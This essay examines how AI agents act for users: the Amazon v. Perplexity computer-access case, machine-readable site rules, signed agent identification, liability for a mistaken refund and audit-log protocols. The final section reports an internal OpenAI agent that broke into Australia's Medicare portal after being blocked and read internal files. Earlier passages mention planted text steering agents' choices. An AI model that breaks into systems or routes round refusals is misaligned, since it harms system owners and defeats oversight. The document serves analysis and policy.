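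The trials used an earlier design with three mandates, for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. The current rule that verification must run in ordinary code might prevent some of the data leaks, if companies also apply it to customers' identities. It would not change the ranking of the shoes, because the agent still chooses the product. If the user were absent and had signed a list of acceptable shoes, the merchant would reject a planted product that wasn't on it. But if the planted text had already influenced the agent when it drew up the list, the list she signed could include that product.

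## Can a provider refuse an agent that the user has authorised?

A user decides who may use her account, and she can sign a task or a mandate to show a provider that an agent acts for her. The provider may still refuse the agent, because it decides who may use its servers.

A provider can easily refuse an agent that has its own credential. The payment provider could cancel the retailer's key, and every refund call that used it would fail. An agent that uses a website through the customer's login is harder to refuse, because its requests look like hers. The provider then has to recognise the agent some other way, or persuade a court to order the agent's operator to stop.

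In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, compared this conflict to borrowing a friend's key to a safe deposit box. The borrower still needs the bank's permission to enter the building, and the bank can ban him if he arrives with a shotgun. The comparison implies that the user's consent is never enough. Ten years later, the same court ruled for the operator of an AI agent, though on a different question.

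### How Amazon and Perplexity came to court

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Smith's (2026) opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* describes how the Assistant shops. When a user asks for an item on Amazon.com, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the Assistant follows in the user's browser.

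Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, and repeated this afterwards. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also claims that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and that Perplexity resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

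The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant without blocking the customer's own browsing. Amazon at first identified and blocked the Assistant, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string.

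Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. She relied on *Power Ventures*, as Mondaq recounts, though she had indicated in a tentative ruling that the decision was close. The order never took effect because she delayed it for seven days and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

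The appeal judges heard arguments in June. One of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity itself then used to enter Amazon's computers. Stockopedia quotes him as adding that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. On 4 August 2026, the panel, including Tung, rejected the view of the facts he had suggested and cancelled the injunction.

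### Why the court held that the user accessed Amazon's computers

Under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and thereby obtained information, and that there were losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The court concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't consider the other requirements or decide whether a user's permission can override a provider's refusal.

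The court took its definition of access, entering a computer system or a part of one, from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court asked whether the "gates" to the information were up or down, and held that he had not exceeded his authorised access because the database was open to him whatever his motive. The law firm ZwillGen notes that many important web-scraping cases have been about the gates. The appeal in *Perplexity* depended instead on who had accessed the system.

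The court reasoned as follows.

1. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses anything.
2. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's computer. They do not communicate directly with Amazon's servers.
3. Perplexity might still have used the Assistant as its own means of entry. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user had entered, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entry by Perplexity.
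4. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so a court should resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might also have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

Each side had cited an earlier case, and the court found neither a perfect match.

| Case | What the software did | How it reached the platform | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
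| *Power Ventures* (2016) | Sent promotional messages through users' Facebook accounts | Power's own systems used the accounts | Power was liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop |
| *BrandTotal* (2022) | Recorded data that Facebook had already sent to users | An extension in the user's browser | The trial court declined to impose liability for this extension |
| *Perplexity* (2026) | Navigated Amazon and shopped | The user's browser, following instructions from Perplexity's servers | Amazon was unlikely to prove access by Perplexity |

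The court in *Power Ventures* assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook's computers, and mostly analysed authorization. The *Perplexity* panel could therefore treat access as an open question without overruling the earlier case. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had strongly criticised the injunction, acknowledges in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the decision was not the outright reversal of *Power Ventures* that some had hoped for.

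The lack of contact between the two companies' servers mattered a great deal to the court, but it was not enough to decide the case, or the third step would have been unnecessary. That step is the weakest part of the opinion. The user chose the goal and Perplexity's servers worked out how to navigate the site, but the court gave little explanation of why only choosing the goal counted as entering. It left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity had enough control over the Assistant to gain entry itself.

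### What has happened since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling concerned only the injunction, so the lawsuit continued in the trial court before Judge Chesney. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon could prove that they did, it would remove one of the main facts behind the August ruling.

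At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). These claims could succeed if Amazon proves its allegations, but the court has not yet found them to be true.

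### An operator whose own servers make the call

Most API agents work differently from Comet. The retailer's runtime is on its own servers and calls the payment provider directly. A court would easily find that the retailer accessed the payment provider's computers, so the dispute would be about authorization. While the key is valid, the retailer has the payment provider's permission. If the payment provider cancelled the key and the retailer kept making calls with a key borrowed from another merchant, *Power Ventures* would be the closer precedent, and the other merchant's consent might not protect the retailer.

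The same problem could arise for a shopping agent that runs in the operator's data centre and logs in with the customer's password. National Law Review lists several facts that could change the result, including direct contact between servers, control over the user's credentials, activity without a specific instruction and attempts to get around technical restrictions. Two products that offer the same service could therefore have different legal positions because one runs on the customer's laptop and the other in the cloud.

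Even then, the provider would have to show that it had barred the agent's access. *Van Buren* left open whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and written policies do too. A provider that has revoked a token or blocked an account is therefore in a safer position than one that has only published a policy against agents.

### Contract and tort claims

The Ninth Circuit wrote in a footnote that its decision does not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, who agreed to them when they opened their accounts. A customer who sends an agent to the store may breach her contract even if nobody has broken a hacking law. Amazon could close her account, but it has an obvious commercial reason not to sue its customers.

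Contract law is harder to use against the operator. Amazon would have to show that the operator itself agreed to the terms, or bring a claim such as interference with contract, which applies to someone who knowingly causes another person to break an agreement. It could also claim trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's property. In California, that claim generally requires harm to the computer system or its functioning, so a few extra page views would probably not be enough. The Ninth Circuit did not address whether any tort claim would succeed.

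Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear with McCarthy's article, cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) as a sign that a software supplier can still lose. As he understands the murky facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, even though the brokers operated the software.

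### The arguments for each side

Amazon's best argument is that a customer can only grant access to what is hers. She can let an agent see her orders, but she doesn't own the store, pay for its servers or deal with the consequences of a security failure. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also argues that the Assistant is more than a browser because Perplexity's servers direct its actions.

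Perplexity's best argument is that Amazon has already given the customer access, and she should be free to choose the software she uses. Safari can fill in her address and card number at checkout, but nobody would claim that Apple had accessed Amazon's computers. On this view, the same is true of a more capable tool. Accepting the argument would also protect people other than shoppers. The Knight First Amendment Institute told the court that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that depend on users sharing access to their accounts.

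Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Amazon launched its own agent products in 2025, and Perplexity has said Amazon objects because AI agents don't see the ads on its pages, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon's evidence of a security risk was limited. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's.

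The security argument seems stronger as a reason to make agents identify themselves than as a reason to exclude them all. If agents identified themselves, Amazon could cut off one that leaked passwords without blocking the others. But identification would also make it easier for Amazon to block agents for commercial reasons, which gives Perplexity a motive to keep its agent unidentified.

Amazon has since shown that it can refuse an agent without a court's help. In September 2026, it asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September. Constantin reports that Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords. Amazon evidently recognised Muse from other signs, so a provider can sometimes detect an agent that doesn't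 identify itself. However, such methods may miss some agents or block real customers.

### Limits that the provider publishes

A provider can also publish its rules in a form that software can read and expect operators to follow them. The oldest common example is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994 for crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, and it became a formal internet standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. In the example that follows, the retailer is the provider, and its customers send their own shopping agents to its website. Its file might contain this:

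```
User-agent: ExampleShopper
Disallow: /checkout/
```

These lines are a request for a program called ExampleShopper to stay out of the checkout pages. The file can name programs and web addresses, but it cannot allow an agent to view a basket while forbidding it to submit an order from the same page. RFC 9309 also states that the rules are not a form of access authorization. A program that ignores the file still receives the page unless the server blocks it.

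Operators also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to an agent that a user has sent. In 2025, Perplexity stated in its documentation that its program for fetching pages at a user's request generally ignored the file, because a person had asked for the page.

A 2026 proposal called agent-permissions.json covers actions as well as addresses. The retailer could publish a file like this simplified one:

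```json
{
  "metadata": { "schema_version": "1.0.0" },
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#place-order", "allowed": false }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {
      "directive": "MUST",
      "description": "Ask the customer before sending a refund claim."
    }
  ],
  "api": [
    { "type": "openapi", "endpoint": "https://retailer.example/api" }
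  ]
}
```

The `metadata` field identifies the format version. Each entry in `resource_rules` combines a type of action with a selector, a short pattern that picks out parts of a web page. Here, an agent may read everything but may not click the button that places an order. The `action_guidelines` field holds plain-language instructions that the agent's model has to interpret. The `api` field points to an interface that the retailer would prefer agents to use, where the retailer could issue each agent a token with its own limits.

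An operator can enforce the button rule in ordinary code, for example by making its browser block the click. But the retailer's server receives only the resulting order from a logged-in customer, which looks the same whether she or her agent pressed the button. Like the $100 ceiling written only in the retailer's policy, the rule has no effect on an operator that ignores it unless the server can identify which orders come from agents.

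The instruction about refund claims is even harder to enforce. If the agent submits a claim for the cracked kettle, the retailer can see the claim but not whether the agent asked the customer first. The retailer could add a confirmation page that requires her fingerprint, which would work without recognising the agent, but every customer would have to use it.

### Signed agent identification

A user-agent string is a poor way to recognise agents because any program can send any string. A malicious scraper can claim to be a well-known search engine, and an agent can claim to be Chrome. Web Bot Auth addresses the first problem with signatures, building on RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing web requests. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force took up Web Bot Auth in 2025.

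1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs parts of each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site it is addressed to, the time of signing and an expiry time. The request can also name the operator's website.
3. The provider obtains the public key and checks the signature and the times.
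4. The provider applies whatever rule it has chosen for that operator, such as allowing it to browse but not to buy.

| What the retailer wants to know | What a valid signature tells it |
|---|---|
| Which operator sent the request? | The holder of the key published on that operator's website signed it |
| Was the request meant for this site? | Yes, because the signature covers the site's name |
| Did the customer authorise the order? | Nothing |
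| Has anyone changed the contents of the order? | Nothing, unless the operator also signed a hash of the contents |
| Will the agent follow the retailer's rules? | Nothing, though the retailer can block that operator if it doesn't |

Web Bot Auth prevents an unknown agent from posing as a trusted one, but it can't prevent an agent from posing as a human customer, because an unsigned request may come from a person or from an agent whose operator preferred not to sign. Even if the method had been in general use, Amazon could not have used it to detect the Assistant unless Perplexity had agreed to sign its requests.

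Signing is also easier for agents that run on an operator's servers than for those that run on a user's device. If Perplexity put one private key into every copy of Comet, a user could extract it and sign requests from other software. Perplexity could instead give each copy its own key or sign each request on its servers, but either would take more work.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses a browser in the cloud, began signing its requests in 2025. Amazon Web Services added signing to the hosted browser it offers agent developers, and Cloudflare checks signatures for websites that use its network. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol for shopping agents is built on the same kind of signature. These examples show that the method works in commercial products, but not what share of agents sign their requests.

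An operator has a reason to sign only if providers treat signed agents better than unsigned ones. If a store blocks every agent it recognises, signing makes an agent easier to block. The store could instead let signed agents place orders through its API and search its catalogue at a higher rate than anonymous visitors. It could then slow down or challenge unsigned traffic that behaves like software, at the risk of annoying some human customers.

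## Who is answerable when an authorised call does harm?

A provider will carry out a mistaken call if it has no reason to refuse it. Suppose the retailer owed the customer $60 for her cracked kettle, but its refund agent returned the full $5,000 from her other order, overpaying her by $4,940. To work out who is answerable, it helps to ask separately who could have stopped the refund, who had promised to stop it and who bears the loss.

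### Three versions of a bad refund

In one version, the retailer's gate fails. An employee typed two extra zeros into the ceiling, so the gate let the $5,000 through.

In another case, the provider accepts a limit but does not enforce it. Its authorization server writes the $100 limit into the token, but its refund server checks only the scope.

A call can also pass every check and still do harm. The customer wrote, "Please sort out my cracked kettle," and the agent refunded $60 on the right charge. She says she wanted a new kettle, which now costs $75, not a refund.

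| Version | Who could have stopped it | Who had promised to | Who bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate failed | The retailer, or the provider if it had had a rule | Nobody outside the retailer | The retailer, $4,940 |
| The provider ignored the limit | The provider | The provider, if the contract treats an accepted limit as a promise | The retailer, $4,940 |
| Every check passed | The retailer, by asking her what she wanted | The retailer, if its returns policy gives her the choice | The customer, $15 |

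The retailer loses the same amount from its balance in the first two versions, but it has a claim against the provider only when the provider broke a promise. The power to stop a refund isn't enough to make the provider answerable, because its servers can refuse any request, and it would then have to answer for every mistake its customers made.

If the contract capped the provider's liability at the past year's fees, say $3,000, the retailer would recover at most $3,000 of its $4,940 loss through that claim. If the outside support firm had run the gate that failed, the retailer could claim against the firm for not applying the limit, but still not against the provider.

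### Actual and apparent authority

Under agency law in common-law countries such as the United States, an agent's acts generally bind the principal, the person the agent acts for, if the agent had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the agent could reasonably believe the principal had authorised, based on what the principal communicated to the agent. Apparent authority covers what an outsider could reasonably believe the principal had authorised, based on the principal's words or conduct towards that outsider.

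For example, the retailer might put a clerk in charge of its refund desk and privately tell him never to refund more than $100. If he refunds $400, he exceeds his actual authority. But a bank that knows only that he runs the desk may still be able to hold the retailer to the refund.

A language model isn't a legal person, and the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant as a tool when it ruled on computer access. A court would probably ask what the retailer had authorised and communicated, and treat the software as the retailer's means of acting. A legal commentary article on Mondaq argues that these categories are old, but the facts get harder to establish when software interprets an instruction instead of passing it on.

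The $100 policy in the retailer's files resembles the private instruction to the clerk. The retailer set up a key that permits refunds, so the provider can make a good argument that it was reasonable to treat a $5,000 request as the retailer's own. That argument is much weaker if the $100 ceiling was in the token, because the provider had received the limit. Putting the limit where the provider can read it may therefore help the retailer in a dispute, even if the provider's software ignores it.

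Apparent authority comes from something the principal, here the retailer, said or did, so a thief doesn't gain it just by holding the retailer's key. The provider would do better to rely on a contract term that makes the retailer responsible for its keys.

A valid credential also doesn't establish what the principal wanted. In Mondaq's example, an office manager tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. It is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase is below the spending limit and within the agent's rule on substitutes, yet the manager may never have agreed to a new merchant or the extra charge. There is more room for dispute when the agent makes more of the decisions. If the manager had picked the product, merchant and price herself, and the software had only completed the checkout, there would be little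 to argue about.

A purchase can bind the user to the merchant and still breach the operator's obligations to the user. If a customer who wanted a quiet kettle signed her shopping agent's list of three kettles and received a loud one from it, the merchant could point to her signature. She would have a stronger complaint against the operator whose agent listed that kettle.

### What a contract has to settle

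Agency law depends on what people could reasonably believe, which is hard to predict for a new kind of software. A contract can settle some of these questions in advance. The table gives possible clauses for the retailer's contract with its payment provider.

| Point in dispute | Clause that favours the provider | Clause that favours the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the key | The retailer answers for every request made with it | The retailer answers only until it reports the key stolen |
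| A limit the provider accepted | The provider offers limits without any guarantee | The provider repays whatever it refunds above the limit |
| A cancelled token | The retailer answers until the cancellation reaches every server | The provider answers from the moment it receives the cancellation |
| Conflicting logs | The provider's log decides | A third party named in the contract decides |

A clause about "every request made with the key" would cover an AI agent's requests without mentioning agents. It would also cover a call that results from an instruction planted by a customer, since the agent makes that call with the retailer's key.

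The clause on cancelled tokens matters because, under Cruz's draft, a cancellation can take up to 60 seconds to reach every server. If the retailer cancelled a token at 10:00:00 and the agent used it at 10:00:40, the provider could have paid $5,000 on a cancelled token while still meeting its technical duty, and only the contract would determine who bears that loss.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) also borrows from contract law, where a delegator hands a duty to a delegate, who performs it for the obligee, the party entitled to the performance. In the paper's access-control framework, a person is the delegator and the software agent is the delegate. This may be a useful way to write access rules, but software can't pay damages, so in a dispute the delegate has to be an organisation. If the retailer hires the support firm to handle refunds, the firm is the delegate and the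 customer is the obligee. Hiring the firm doesn't normally release the retailer from what it owes the customer.

### When the two logs disagree

Any of these claims needs evidence, and each company controls its own records. Suppose the support firm's log shows that its gate blocked a $5,000 refund at 10:02, while the provider's database shows that it paid one at 10:02. Li and Xia (2026) examine this kind of conflict in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* and propose a test for when a claim needs evidence that an outside party can check for itself. The test has three conditions, which must all hold for the same claim.

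1. Whether the claim holds depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls.
2. Someone has to rely on the claim without letting the party that makes it control both the claim and the proof.
3. People must still be able to check or settle the claim after something goes wrong, such as a cancelled permission, an outage or a dispute.

A retailer that runs its own gate can use its own records to check whether a refund met its internal policy. Whether the provider can hold the retailer to the same refund depends on both the retailer's delegation and the provider's record. The provider has to rely on the answer, which matters most after the retailer objects. Together, these three conditions call for a shared way of checking evidence, but not necessarily a central service.

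Li and Xia also distinguish several properties that people tend to confuse. If the firm signed its log, the signature can show that the "blocked" entry came from the firm and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the log is complete, because the firm may have left out a second call. It also doesn't settle the entry's legal effect, which depends on the contract, the law or a ruling. Li and Xia warn of "evidence laundering", in which a compromised system signs a false record and the valid signature makes the record look trustworthy.

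Both logs in the example could even be accurate. Further records might help to explain the conflict.

| Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The gate blocked one call and an old script made another | The two logs show different request identifiers |
| The gate marked the call as blocked after it had already gone out | The identifiers match, and the provider received the call before the gate's entry |
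| The firm added the entry later | A copy of the log that someone else kept from that time lacks the entry |
| The provider recorded a refund it never paid | The retailer's balance and the customer's card show no payment |

The first two explanations can be told apart only if the firm sends an identifier with each request and both sides store it. Under Li and Xia's scheme, each party adds its own signed statements about an action and can't overwrite the other's. A verifier that both sides accept then compares identifiers, times and causes. If the records still conflict, the verifier leaves the contradiction unresolved for an adjudicator the two companies named before the incident.

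The scheme also requires the verifier to check whether a permission was valid at the time of the refund, not the investigation. Otherwise, an ordinary refund would look unauthorised if the retailer cancelled the token the next day.

Li and Xia's work is conceptual. They built no prototype, consulted no expert panel and had no independent people apply the test to see whether their answers would match. They propose a way to evaluate future systems but report no results from it. The test seems useful as a checklist for drafting a contract, but there is no evidence yet that it would settle real disputes faster or more fairly.

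### A receipt that the user signs

If the support firm holds the only record of what the retailer approved, the retailer can't easily prove that the firm exceeded that approval. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that the user, here the retailer's finance manager, sign a receipt before the agent starts.

1. The firm shows her its instructions to the agent, with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time window.
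2. She reviews them and signs a record that contains the permissions, the prohibitions, the time window and a hash of the instructions.
3. The signed receipt goes into an append-only log, which returns a timestamp and proof of the entry.
4. Only then may the agent act. Before each action, its software checks the receipt, including whether she has cancelled it and whether the firm's current instructions still match the hash.

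If the instructions set a limit of $100 and the firm later claimed that she had approved refunds of $5,000, the receipt would contradict that claim. The standard permission fields name only an operation and a resource, so the $100 limit would appear in the instructions as evidence but not in a field that a verifier could enforce.

The receipt can also commit the firm to a particular model. The firm computes a hash from the model's name, its version, the system prompt, the runtime settings and the receipt itself. The agent's software recomputes the hash just before the agent runs. If the name, prompt or settings have changed, the protocol treats the change as malicious and blocks the agent, even if the firm only corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt. If only the version has changed, the protocol treats the change as an update by the model's vendor, and by default the agent stops until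 a person approves.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. The hash covers the model's name and version but not its internal parameters, so a vendor could alter the model without changing the hash by keeping the same version number. Nelson also notes that a match doesn't show that the model is safe or well configured. Protected hardware is supposed to sign the measurement, but the default test mode uses an ordinary software key instead.

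Nelson's claim that anyone can prove a change in the operator's instructions from the public log alone seems too strong. The log can show what the instructions were when the manager signed, but an investigator also needs the instructions the agent received, and the firm controls those. The firm's side also performs all the checks, so a dishonest firm could skip them. The receipt would still help the retailer afterwards, but it wouldn't stop the refund.

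Each log entry contains a hash of the one before, which reveals any deletion or insertion in the middle of the log. But the log's keeper could still cut off the latest entries or show different versions to different people, so Nelson recommends an independently monitored log to catch this.

The draft of 13 June 2026 is an informational document that Nelson submitted independently, so it isn't an internet standard. His company, Authproof, offers a hosted service based on it.

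### Records that two companies sign

A user's receipt covers the start of a task. If the retailer's agent then hands part of the work to the support firm's agent, an investigator may need to know which company released a particular message and whether the retailer approved the handover. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes one kind of record for each question.

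The company's runtime signs a hash of every output it releases, using a key the model never holds. If planted text leads the company's agent to request a $5,000 refund, the runtime will sign that request like any other, and the record will show where the request came from.

Liu and Yu compare handover designs in which only the receiving company signs with one in which both companies sign. The outcomes differ when someone steals a key.

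| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Only the receiving company signs | Both companies sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The support firm's | Claim a handover that the retailer never approved | Succeeds | Fails |
| The retailer's | Change the retailer's record after the firm has referred to it | Fails | Fails |
| Either company's | Rewrite a series of that company's own latest records | Succeeds | Succeeds |
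| Both | Invent a handover between the two | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A second signature therefore protects the retailer from false claims about what it delegated. A thief who has the firm's key can still sign messages in the firm's name. The retailer also has to be online to sign each handover, or the task stops.

Liu and Yu altered records in 27,000 trials, and their verifier accepted none of the invalid ones. They point out that this tests whether the code follows the design, not how strong the design is. In a live test with a small language model and a real tool call, all 30 tasks produced valid records under the two-signature design, while a claim signed with only the receiving side's key failed. Keeping records added only about 5% to the average task time (813 milliseconds, up from 771), but all the services in that test ran on one computer. In a separate test on three cloud servers,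 all 1,000 two-signature records were valid, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. Neither test involved independent companies, which would also have to agree on whose keys to accept and how to replace them.

### The Medicare portal: an agent with no delegation

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian government website without permission, so there was no permission to pass on or limit. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a health institute and turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then read internal files and settings, listed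 other files and created a small test file.

The agent used no private account or password, so there was no token to check and no delegation to prove. The set P of requests this server accepted included commands from any visitor who found the flaw.

Both sides could have stopped it. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, told a parliamentary committee in October that the incident should not have happened. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), he said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this let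 OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. That is one example from the company itself, so it doesn't show how many cases the alarm would miss.

The government has stressed that its server did refuse the agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent met clear blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But the agent got through, and the government didn't notice the breach until OpenAI reported it. Albanese said that the investigation would also examine why. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

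In the refund dispute, the provider had its own record of the payment, but here the first account of what the agent did came from OpenAI, which ran it. OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and the government also believes that the agent reached no personal data. With help from its signals intelligence agency, the government ordered a forensic investigation that could check OpenAI's account against the traces left on the server.

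OpenAI was slow to report the breach, and the government was slow to pick up the report. Information Age's timeline shows that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Albanese called the delay in notifying the government deeply disappointing, and the government later described the disclosure as inadequate. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

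It isn't clear that OpenAI had a duty to report anything. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that giving notice was currently at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On a separate incident involving a wiki, OpenAI wrote that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

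In November, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review, including mandatory reporting. He also announced an AI regulator with the power to impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

OpenAI may face no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news story, reports that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of a formal report doesn't establish that. The review asked the government to consider a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct. Under that offence, an operator would owe a duty to the owners of systems its agents might enter, even if it had no contract with them and had promised them nothing.
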